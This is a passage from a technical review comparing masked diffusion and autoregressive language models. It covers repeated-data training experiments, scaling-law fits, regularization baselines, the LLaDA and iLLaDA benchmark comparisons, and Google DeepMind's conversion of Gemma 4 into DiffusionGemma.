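The losses do show how long each model kept improving. The AR model's loss on held-out stories was lowest at step 14,000 and then rose, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training data. The masked model was still improving at step 20,000. By then each model had gone through the stories about six and a half times, whereas the models in the large scaling experiments had enough text to go through it only once.

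## Training experiments on limited data

Developers may run out of new text and have to train on the same text more than once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3% a year.

One pass over the training text is an epoch. After enough epochs, a model begins to overfit, memorising the training text instead of learning general patterns. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, but its validation loss, measured on text it has not seen, starts to rise. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that AR models learn almost as much from four epochs on the same text as from one epoch on four times as much text, and that later epochs add less and less. Two groups reported in 2025 that masked diffusion models can keep learning for hundreds of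 epochs and end up ahead of AR models.

### Two hundred small models

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that experiments with fresh data cannot distinguish whether a model needs more compute or more text, because they increase both together. They trained 100 AR models and 100 masked diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of English web text. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 epochs. Both types had the same network design and training settings.

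With 100 million tokens, the best AR model reached a validation loss of 3.71 nats after 50 epochs, and its loss rose with further training. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting, but it used about 29 times as much compute (1.24 × 10²⁰ FLOPs against 4.32 × 10¹⁸). By the 6ND rule, the diffusion model had roughly 415 million parameters and the AR model 145 million.

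After one epoch, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, at the sizes earlier scaling laws recommend, had losses of 10.65 and 7.07 respectively. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing.

The diffusion model also did better on eight of nine standard tests. It scored 68.7% against 58.1% on SciQ, which consists of school science questions, and 15.2% against 10.9% on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. Other tests are not very informative for models this small. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the scores were 49.4% and 46.0%, both below chance. With 500 million tokens, a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters did better on seven of the nine tests after 130 epochs, when Prabhudesai and colleagues ran out of compute.

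### The critical compute

To predict when diffusion overtakes, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a law that Muennighoff's group had proposed for repeated data. It replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number D′, in which each epoch counts for a little less than the one before:

D′ = U + U · R · (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of epochs, and R is a fitted constant that is larger when repeated text loses its value more slowly. With one epoch, D′ equals U. As the number of epochs grows, D′ approaches (1 + R) · U, so extra compute can't raise the value of a fixed dataset beyond that limit. The fitted values were R ≈ 494 for diffusion models and R ≈ 31 for AR models. After 100 epochs, a diffusion model has therefore learned as much as it would from about 91U fresh tokens, and an AR model as much as from about 31U.

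The critical compute is the budget at which the two fitted laws give the same loss. With C in FLOPs and U in tokens, it is:

C_crit = 2.12 × 10^1.956 × U^2.174 ≈ 192 · U^2.174

For U = 100 million, U^2.174 is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and multiplying by 192 gives a threshold of 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The best diffusion model at this data size used about 2.6 times that amount. A model of its size would reach the threshold after roughly 190 epochs. Doubling the amount of text multiplies the threshold by about 4.5.

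The formula fits AR models less well than diffusion models. It assumes that every extra epoch helps at least slightly, so it cannot describe overfitting, as Kim and colleagues point out. It accounts for 98% of the variation in the diffusion losses but only 76% in the AR losses.

### Masking as data augmentation

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the result to the contexts each model predicts from. Take the sentence "The cat sat down". On every epoch, an AR model predicts "sat" from "The cat". A masked diffusion model may have to predict "sat" from any of eight contexts, such as "The" and "down", "cat" alone, or no words. In a passage of 2,048 tokens the number of possible contexts is enormous, so the model is almost never trained on the same prediction twice, and memorising helps it much less. Cropping and flipping training images, known as data augmentation, has a similar effect.

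If this is right, an AR model should also benefit from more varied training tasks. Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried hiding some input tokens and randomly switching off attention weights, but neither lowered the validation loss of a 140-million-parameter AR model. They then trained a 278-million-parameter model on passages in several orders. With 16 orders, its loss after 100 epochs came close to a diffusion model's.

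The software made each token order by adding random noise to the token positions and sorting them again. Even in the most disturbed order, the noise had a standard deviation of only 15 positions in a passage of 2,048 tokens, so tokens mostly moved a short distance. A model may therefore not need to learn every order to get much of the benefit.

### One billion tokens, 480 times

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on more text. They trained each model on 96 billion tokens in total and varied the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion, which they consider typical of clinical records or text in less common languages, to the full 96 billion. With little unique text, the 1-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook the AR model of the same size. The crossover came later as the amount of unique text grew, and above about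 1.5 billion unique tokens it did not happen within the 96 billion tokens of training. The crossover came sooner with larger models. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an AR model trained on 1.5 billion, and Ni and colleagues conclude that diffusion gets more than three times as much out of each unique token.

In one run, a diffusion model trained on the same 1 billion tokens for 480 epochs. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, and 33% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Autoregressive training reached 41% and 29%. Chance is 25% on both tests, so the diffusion model's HellaSwag score is well above chance, but the MMLU scores are low for both models. The diffusion model's scores were still rising when training ended. In other runs of up to 1,000 epochs, diffusion models eventually overfit,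 and they did so sooner when they were larger or had less text.

Ni and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model pulled ahead early in training on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but only near the end on HumanEval, a similar set. They suspect this difference comes from the testing procedure, since the models saw three worked examples before each MBPP task and none before HumanEval.

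Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs at least 100 times the training FLOPs of an AR model to reach its best performance. They credit its advantage on limited data to prediction in any order, more computation per token, and the augmentation that comes from masking. To test the effect of augmentation alone, they masked between 10% and 90% of an AR model's input tokens. Masking 10% worked best, but the model still performed well below diffusion. Dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero during training, also helped, but not enough to match diffusion.

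On a personal website, Ni criticises the study by Prabhudesai and colleagues for its loss formulation, metrics, scaling law and unfair settings for AR models. The complaint about settings proved very important and applies to both studies.

### AR models with stronger regularization

Regularization is any change to training that discourages memorization. The most common kind in language models is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so that only patterns that recur in the data stay strong. Most developers set it to 0.1, a value that became standard when models saw each token about once. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for AR models trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens. The best weight decay rose with model size and reached 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. At the usual value, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did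 worse than one with 600 million, but with tuned settings, larger models always did better.

Kim and colleagues then averaged the predictions of several separately trained AR models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method, even with unlimited compute. This figure is not directly comparable with diffusion's threefold advantage, because Kim and colleagues measured loss and Ni and colleagues used test scores, but it shows that the standard AR recipe leaves much room for improvement.

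In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained AR and diffusion models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and averaged their scores on six tests. The ordinary AR model scored 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. An AR model that received diffusion-style masked input, but still predicted the next token from left to right, scored 48.0%, so in this experiment masking explained nearly all of diffusion's gain and prediction in any order added almost nothing. AR models with stronger regularization scored higher than all three, with 50.0% for a weight decay of 0.5 and 51.3% for a dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers.

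Masking may have worked so much better for Gao and colleagues because they drew a new masking rate, anywhere from 0 to 100%, for every passage, whereas Ni and colleagues used one fixed rate per model. Gao and colleagues' diffusion model was still improving after 120 epochs, so the experiment does not show which method would perform better after several hundred.

In the most direct test, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained diffusion and autoregressive models on 100 million tokens of web text, first with the usual weight decay and then with values between 0.8 and 1.6. The table gives validation loss in nats; the diffusion values are bounds on the loss.

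| Training recipe | 140M parameters | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| AR, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Masked diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| AR, strong weight decay and masked-input loss | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model outperforms the autoregressive (AR) model by up to 0.3 nats, as in the 2025 studies. With strong weight decay, both models improve and the AR model is slightly ahead at every size. The AR model also reaches its result in fewer epochs. At 257 million parameters it trained for 16, while the diffusion model's schedule ran to 500. Xu and colleagues conclude that weak regularization of the AR models largely explains the earlier gap.

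The comparison is also uneven. The researchers tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each size of AR model, but they reused the AR weight decay values for the diffusion models and did not tune the other settings. Tuned diffusion models might do better.

The last row of the table shows that masking also helps the AR model. The model trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with up to half of its tokens masked, and the masked copy has 0.4 times the weight in the loss. The gain over strong weight decay alone grows from about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 in the largest models. Xu and colleagues estimate that the gain is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much unique text. The model still generates text left to right.

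*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of augmentations on an AR model with 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million tokens. Without augmentation, validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 epochs. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, and masking 15% lowered it to 3.910. The best combination replaced 5% of the tokens, reversed half of the passages, and sometimes trained the model to predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. It reached a loss of 3.805 after 68 epochs.

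These gains probably overstate what augmentation adds to a well-tuned model, because Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a small fraction of the value Xu and colleagues found best for models of similar size. Chen and colleagues also did not train a diffusion model for comparison. The essay *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) predicts that random corruption will generally beat more orderly ways of hiding information when text is scarce, but notes that nobody has shown diffusion to be the best way to corrupt text.

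### Bounds and overconfidence

The diffusion losses in these comparisons are upper bounds, so the original result of 3.55 for diffusion against 3.71 for AR understates diffusion's lead. The result of Xu and colleagues is uncertain for the same reason. With strong weight decay, their AR models lead by 0.11 nats at 140 million parameters, 0.06 at 257 million and 0.02 at 664 million. When *DUEL* rescored diffusion models trained on fresh data, the best loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs fell by 0.07 nats. The same correction would put diffusion slightly ahead at the two larger sizes. However, neither Prabhudesai and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report exact scores, and the slack in the bound may differ for models trained on repeated text.

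Validation loss can be misleading for AR models too. Ni and colleagues tracked an AR model through 64 epochs of training on 1.5 billion tokens. After it began to overfit, it became overconfident and assigned lower probabilities to both right and wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. But the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers kept widening, so the model kept improving at choosing the right one.

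This does not hold for every test. On their project page, Prabhudesai and colleagues report scores for AR models trained with as much compute as the diffusion model, well past the point of overfitting. Compared with the AR model with the best validation loss, these models scored higher on HellaSwag (29.0%, up from 27.4%) but lower on SciQ (50.5%, down from 58.1%) and Lambada (5.5%, down from 10.9%). The diffusion model beat the overfitted AR models on eight of the nine tests.

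### Corpora of commercial size

Large developers have far more text than any of these experiments used. Gao and colleagues drew their sample from a public mixture of 3.9 trillion tokens, and they put the training text of Qwen3-0.6B, a small AR model from Alibaba, at 36 trillion. For 3.9 trillion tokens, the formula for the critical compute gives about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. An ordinary training run, with a single pass over that text and a model sized by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so diffusion would overtake AR only at about 100,000 times that compute.

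That figure extrapolates a fit on 25 to 100 million tokens by more than four orders of magnitude, and larger experiments suggest that it is too high. By the 6ND rule, the diffusion model that Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a little over half of the critical compute, and it led on most tests. The Python model of Ni and colleagues used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, whereas the formula gives 10²⁴ for 10 billion tokens. Both crossovers are in test scores, while the formula concerns loss, and both are against AR models trained without the strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend. Better AR baselines would delay the crossover or remove it.

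Diffusion therefore seems most promising where text is scarce and compute is cheap, as with code in a single programming language. It may also suit instruction tuning, because good example answers are rare and the diffusion model iLLaDA benefited from many epochs of tuning. For general pretraining on trillions of tokens, an AR model still needs several times less compute than a diffusion model.

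## Benchmarks of large diffusion models trained from scratch

Most of the matched experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Evidence about larger diffusion models comes mainly from benchmark reports, in which developers train one model at great cost and compare its test scores with those of AR models released by other companies. The best-documented cases are LLaDA and its successor iLLaDA, masked diffusion models with 8 billion parameters. They come from a group around Shen Nie at Renmin University of China, which also ran the first scaling experiment for masked diffusion. The group trained both models from scratch ("natively" in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) instead of starting from the weights of an AR model.

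### LLaDA against LLaMA3

In February 2025, Nie, Zhu and colleagues introduced LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Its network closely resembles Meta's LLaMA3 8B, except that every position attends to every other. They pretrained it on 2.3 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, which took 130,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800s, about as many as an AR model of that size would need for the same text. The training compute was roughly 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. They ran the training once without tuning any settings, and they used small AR models to choose the mix of training text, so the mix may suit AR models better than diffusion.

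*Large Language Diffusion Models* compares the LLaDA base model with LLaMA3 8B on zero-shot tests, which give only the question, and few-shot tests, which also give some solved examples. On the eight tests that the later iLLaDA comparison also uses, LLaDA averaged 51.1% and LLaMA3 51.0%. LLaDA was far ahead in mathematics, scoring 70.3% against 48.7% on GSM8K and 31.4% against 16.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It led by less than a point on MMLU and HumanEval. LLaMA3 led by 12 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and by 7 to 9 points on HellaSwag, MBPP and ARC-Challenge, a harder companion to ARC-easy.

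LLaMA3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as LLaDA. Better training text is a more likely explanation for this difference than an advantage of diffusion itself. If diffusion were the cause, it would need about a sixth of the compute of an AR model, the reverse of what the matched experiments found. LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two older AR models, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly as many as LLaDA, and scored 45.9% and 48.2% on MMLU against LLaDA's 65.9%. Nothing in the matched experiments suggests that diffusion alone could add 20 points. Nie and colleagues attribute LLaDA's strong and weak results to differences in the quality and mix of the data, which outsiders cannot check because companies keep their datasets closed.

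LLaDA could also have seen the GSM8K answers during training. To test for this, Nie and colleagues generated new word problems by rule, with all arithmetic done modulo 5, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time. LLaDA solved 64%, 41% and 44% of the problems with four, five and six steps, compared with 38%, 35% and 34% for LLaMA3. With 100 problems per level, only the first difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Memorized answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for LLaDA's GSM8K score, but a model trained on more mathematics would also do well on the new problems.

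The scores also depend on how the developers ran the model. In the first version of the paper, LLaDA scored 47.9% on ARC-Challenge and 72.5% on HellaSwag, but Nie and colleagues had tried five guidance strengths, including none, and reported the best result for each test. The final version leaves guidance out to make the comparison with autoregressive models fair, and the scores are 45.9% and 70.5%. On tests that require a written answer, LLaDA used 1,024 denoising steps for 1,024 tokens, so it finalized about one token per step.

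To control for the data, Nie and colleagues also trained an AR model and a masked model, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same text, and compared LLaDA 8B with a 7-billion-parameter AR model that they had trained earlier on the same data. Across six tests and training compute from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOPs, the two kinds of model performed roughly equally. Diffusion improved faster on MMLU and GSM8K and lagged on PIQA. Nie and colleagues described LLaDA as "outperforming" these baselines in the abstract of the first version, but wrote that it "performs comparably" in the abstract of the conference version.

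This is more favourable to diffusion than the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment of Sahoo and colleagues, in which the AR model led on all six multiple-choice tests. Excluding embeddings, the two largest models in the LLaDA comparison have 7.0 billion and 5.8 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues also did not fit curves, because outliers would have distorted them, so the experiment gives no compute multiple to compare with those of Wang and colleagues.

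### Recalling the line before

AR models have a weakness called the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A's parent is B" can name A's parent but often cannot name B's child, because left-to-right training only taught it to predict B from A. Masked training hides either name at random, so it should teach both directions.

Nie and colleagues tested this with 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, the model had to supply the next line or the previous one. They used the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA with no extra training for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct lines.

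| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (Alibaba) | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 51.8 | 45.6 |

LLaDA recalls far fewer next lines than the other two models, but it recalls previous lines almost as well as next ones, and it beats GPT-4o by 11 points on previous lines. With 496 poems, that lead is too large to be chance. However, the test suits masked training unusually well, because the two lines are adjacent in the training text and masked training directly teaches the model to predict the first from the second.

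He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with facts in *DiffER*. They continued LLaDA's pretraining on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it to answer "A's parent is whom?". The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on "Whose parent is B?", which both reverse the trained direction. He and colleagues conclude that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse.

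Their results suggest that wording matters as well as direction. "Whose child is A?" asks for B given A, just as the training question did, but the model got only 24.5% right. The fine-tuning may have caused some of the failure, because it masked only the answers and so trained a single direction. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on the opposite question, "B's child is whom?", the model scored 94.8% on that direction and 47.9% on "Who is A's parent?". In both cases it could retrieve about half of the facts in the untrained direction, as long as the question used the right phrasing. So bidirectional training seems to weaken the reversal curse without removing it.

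He and colleagues also found that 27% of the errors involved multi-token names that the model had put together wrongly. They tried masking whole names at once and adding some reversed statements to the fine-tuning data, but this raised scores on the three harder questions by only 1 to 4 points.

### iLLaDA and five times as much text

Nie, Min and colleagues released iLLaDA in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (June 2026). It uses the same masked diffusion loss as LLaDA and has the same number of parameters outside the embeddings, 6.98 billion. The largest change is the amount of pretraining text, which rose from 2.3 trillion to 12 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pretraining iLLaDA takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, five times as much as LLaDA.

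The other changes to pretraining are smaller. Passages are up to 8,192 tokens long instead of 4,096, and Nie and colleagues split 30% of them at random into two shorter pieces to get the model used to texts of different lengths. LLaDA had varied the length of only 1% of its passages. Groups of four attention heads now share one set of keys and values, which saves memory if they are cached. The input and output layers share one embedding table, which cuts the parameter count from 8.02 to 7.62 billion. Nie and colleagues held the learning rate constant until the loss stopped falling, then lowered it gradually, after which the loss began to fall again. They did not test these changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much each change, or the extra text, contributed to the improvement over LLaDA.

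The table gives the base models' scores in percent. Dream 7B is a diffusion model converted from Qwen2.5 7B, the AR model in the last column.

| | LLaDA 8B | iLLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B (AR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 2.3T | 12T | 18T + 0.6T | 18T |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 74.8 | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| BBH | 49.7 | 71.3 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.9 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 79.0 |
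| GSM8K | 70.3 | 81.9 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| MATH | 31.4 | 38.4 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| MBPP | 40.0 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Average | 51.1 | 63.9 | 61.4 | 63.3 |

iLLaDA has the best score on MMLU, BBH, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. Qwen2.5 leads on HellaSwag, MATH and MBPP. Dream leads on HumanEval, but that test has only 164 problems and its margin over Qwen2.5 comes to two of them. iLLaDA is 6 to 7 points behind Qwen2.5 on both programming tests, and the near tie in the averages depends heavily on ARC-Challenge. Without that one test, Qwen2.5 would be ahead by 0.6 points on average instead of behind by 0.6.

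The comparison also depends on whose measurements of Qwen2.5 one uses. The scores in the table come from the Dream developers. The earlier LLaDA paper lists Alibaba's higher scores for the same model, including 85.4% on GSM8K, 74.9% on MBPP and 63.7% on ARC-Challenge, the last with 25 solved examples in the prompt. With those scores, iLLaDA would still lead on MMLU and BBH, by less than a point each, but would trail on GSM8K, MBPP and ARC-Challenge. Using Alibaba's figures for these five tests raises Qwen2.5's average from 63.3% to about 68%.

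Even a secure tie with Qwen2.5 would be weak evidence about diffusion as a method. iLLaDA was trained on two thirds as many tokens as Qwen2.5, although the matched experiments imply that a diffusion model needs several times an AR model's compute. Diffusion may catch up at this scale, or iLLaDA may have had better training text. Nie and colleagues give the size of its corpus but not its contents, and they had almost two more years of progress in data preparation to use, since Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. They state that they ran no fully matched comparison with AR models and spent their compute on the 12-trillion-token run instead. The table does show that a masked diffusion model can reach the level of a good AR model from 2024, which LLaDA had not done. The gap between iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 is much wider after instruction tuning.

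### Scoring answers by confidence

On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, LLaDA's score for each possible answer was the usual bound on likelihood, estimated from up to 128 random maskings of the answer. Nie and colleagues replaced it in iLLaDA with a rule that involves no randomness:

1. Mask the whole candidate answer and run the network on the question.
2. Look up the probability that the network gives to the candidate's own token at each masked position, and choose the position where it is highest.
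3. Add the logarithm of that probability to the score, and reveal the token.
4. Run the network again and repeat until no masks remain.

In an example with made-up probabilities, the network scores the candidate "the Eiffel Tower" by first filling in the word with the highest probability, "the", at 0.5. Given "the", it assigns 0.25 to "Tower" and 0.2 to "Eiffel", so it fills in "Tower" next. "Eiffel" then gets 0.8. The product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and the score is its logarithm. Working from left to right, an ideal network would give "Tower" a probability of 1 after "the Eiffel", and the product would again be 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The chain rule holds in any order, so this scoring rule would give an ideal network's exact likelihood.

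Real networks assign the same text different probabilities depending on the order in which they predict its tokens, so the rule no longer gives a likelihood. *DUEL* follows the order the sampler would use, which depends only on the network's own predictions. Nie and colleagues instead choose the order by looking at the candidate, so each answer gets an order that favours it, and the scores of all possible answers need not add up to 1. They say the score is not a likelihood estimate, only a way to compare a fixed set of answers.

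The new rule raised iLLaDA's scores by 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.3 on PIQA and 2.3 on HellaSwag. Two of these tests are in the table of base models, where iLLaDA's average would be about 0.4 points lower with the bound, a difference of more than half its lead over Qwen2.5. LLaDA's scores in the same table still use the bound, so the new rule also makes the improvement from LLaDA to iLLaDA look slightly larger than it is.

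### An independent evaluation

In *Diffusion Language Models*, Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA, Dream and several other diffusion models with one open-source test suite, using Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models as AR baselines. They do not specify whether they tested base or instruction-tuned versions, but LLaDA's 33.5% on HumanEval is much closer to its base score of 35.4% than to its instruction-tuned score of 49.4%. The table lists their scores beside those reported by the models' developers.

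| Test | LLaDA, developers | LLaDA, independent | Dream, developers | Dream, independent | Qwen3-8B, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 70.3 | 65.4 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 87.4 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 33.5 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 63.4 |
| MBPP | 40.0 | 40.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 64.8 |

Bertolani and colleagues' results mostly match the developers' figures. The only large difference is LLaDA's GSM8K score, which is 5 points lower in their tests. Qwen3-8B beats both diffusion models on all five tests, by 1 to 10 points over Dream and 4 to 30 over LLaDA. The comparison favors the diffusion models, because Bertolani and colleagues report each one's best result over several choices of denoising steps and block size, settings that an AR model doesn't have. They did not test iLLaDA, so its scores come only from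 its developers.

The order reversed on Sudoku, where Dream solved 75% of the puzzles, LLaDA 46% and Qwen3-8B 8%. Bertolani and colleagues attribute this to Dream and LLaDA's ability to refine a whole answer at once, which helps when every cell constrains the others. Two diffusion models that work on a small stretch of text at a time solved 1% and 2%, which supports this explanation. Qwen3-8B led again on English-to-German translation, scoring 58.2 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 51.3 for LLaDA and 45.6 for Dream.

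LLaDA used about 1,300 times as many operations as Qwen3-8B to generate its GSM8K answers. One pass through LLaDA's network took 24.8 trillion operations and the full generation took 25,358 trillion, which implies about 1,020 passes, each over the whole passage.

Bertolani and colleagues also compared small models trained on OpenWebText by their perplexity on text from six of the benchmarks. The AR model, a GPT-2, scored 21.0, the uniform-state model Duo scored 24.4, and a masked model scored 28.5. Two block diffusion models did worst, at 36.2 and 36.8, although Wang and colleagues found that blocks improve the loss. The benchmark text includes program code and German and is very different from the web pages the models trained on, which may have hurt some designs more than others.

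## Autoregressive models converted into diffusion models

Few developers have trained a large diffusion model from scratch. Most take a finished AR model and continue training it with a denoising loss, mainly because this takes far less compute. Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, estimate that the main pretraining run for iLLaDA, which was trained from scratch, took about 400,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, while the run that turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B into Dream 7B took about 17,000. The second figure excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to train Qwen2.5. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, report that diffusion models trained from scratch had mostly stayed at or below 8 billion parameters. They reached 100 billion by converting an AR model.

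Comparing a converted model with its AR parent also isolates the effect of diffusion better than comparing separately developed models. iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 differ in training text, tokenizer, network design and tuning, any of which could explain a difference in their scores. A converted model shares its parent's pretraining text and nearly all of its network, which removes the largest unknowns. But conversion adds training on new text, which can raise scores on its own. The parent's developers also designed it for left-to-right generation, so the comparison measures the performance lost by converting such a model, which may be greater than the loss from using diffusion in a model designed for it.

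### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the most informative comparison of this kind, because the team tested the converted model in two modes. They started from Gemma 4 26B, a fully instruction-tuned AR model. It is a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters per token. The two stages of conversion used fewer than 10% of the tokens used to train Gemma 4.

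DiffusionGemma is a uniform-state model that writes in blocks of 256 tokens:

1. The network reads the prompt from left to right and stores its keys and values.
2. The sampler fills a block with random tokens.
3. The same network, now attending in both directions within the block, predicts a probability distribution for the correct token at every position.
4. The sampler keeps the tokens with the least uncertain predictions and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
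5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the network is almost certain about the block and its top choices have stopped changing, or until 48 steps have passed. The network then reads the finished block from left to right, and the next block begins.

The rule in step 4 limits the errors of parallel filling. The sampler goes through the positions from least to most uncertain and stops adding tokens once the total uncertainty of those already chosen exceeds a budget of 0.1. The total correlation of a group of tokens can't exceed the sum of their uncertainties minus the largest one, so the budget caps the total correlation of the tokens chosen in one step. In the New York example, each position has one bit of uncertainty, far above the budget. The sampler keeps one token, perhaps "New", and fills in the other at the next step, when "York" has become certain. The cap holds only if the network estimates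 its uncertainty correctly.

In the first stage of the conversion, supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to repair blocks corrupted with random tokens, given the clean text before them. Gemma 4 can't do this at all before the conversion. A moderate amount of training was enough for good short answers, but the thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, took much longer to recover. Early in the stage, the reasoning often stuttered or looped.

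After this stage the model worked well with up to 192 steps per block, which is close to one token per step. With 48 steps it often fell into repetition, which also triggered the stopping rule too early. A model that is repeating itself predicts the next token with very high confidence, and this ends the process prematurely.

The second stage, SD-RL, combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which trains a fast sampling procedure to match the results of a slow one. The current model acts as its own teacher and answers prompts with a generous step limit. Each update then trains the model to favor answers with higher reward and to produce them in fewer steps. As training makes the model more certain, the stopping rule ends each block sooner, so the teacher also becomes faster and training moves on to shorter and shorter runs. SD-RL raised the average score on two hard tests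 by about 10 points over the first-stage model, while cutting the number of steps and making the outputs nearly half as long.

### One set of weights, decoded in two ways

The converted network still works as an AR model, so the team could load its weights into the original Gemma 4 software and generate text one token at a time. The table gives percentage scores with thinking on. The last row averages the nine reasoning and knowledge tests and five coding tests that the team groups together.

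| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, AR decoding | DiffusionGemma, diffusion decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
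| HumanEval | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of 14 tests | 83.9 | 80.6 | 75.9 |

The middle column separates the loss caused by the changed weights from the loss caused by diffusion decoding. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma under AR decoding generate text in the same way, so the gap between them, 3.3 points on average, comes from the weights. The last two columns share the same weights, so their 4.7-point gap comes from the decoding method. Diffusion decoding accounts for 15 of the 19 points lost on AIME and about 2 of the 8 lost on LiveCodeBench, and the changed weights account for the rest. GSM8K is too easy for these models to show much of either loss.

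This split is imperfect because part of the second gap may reflect incomplete training rather than the method of generation. A network that had learned to denoise better might lose less under diffusion decoding. Output length also differs. On seven of the tests, Gemma 4 used 7,207 tokens on average, while DiffusionGemma used 5,184 under AR decoding and 4,001 under diffusion decoding. Longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems. DiffusionGemma's outputs were shorter than Gemma 4's even under AR decoding, which suggests that the converted weights are partly responsible for the shorter length.

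With thinking off, Gemma 4 scores 80.0 on AIME, while DiffusionGemma scores 57.5 with AR decoding and 50.8 with diffusion decoding, so most of the loss comes from the weights. On LiveCodeBench, the scores in the same order are 72.6, 58.3 and 60.6, so diffusion decoding does slightly better than AR decoding. DiffusionGemma's outputs are again much shorter, at 1,025 and 829 tokens against Gemma 4's 1,816. DiffusionGemma also scores below Gemma 4 on instruction-following and agent tests.

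### Explanations for the gap

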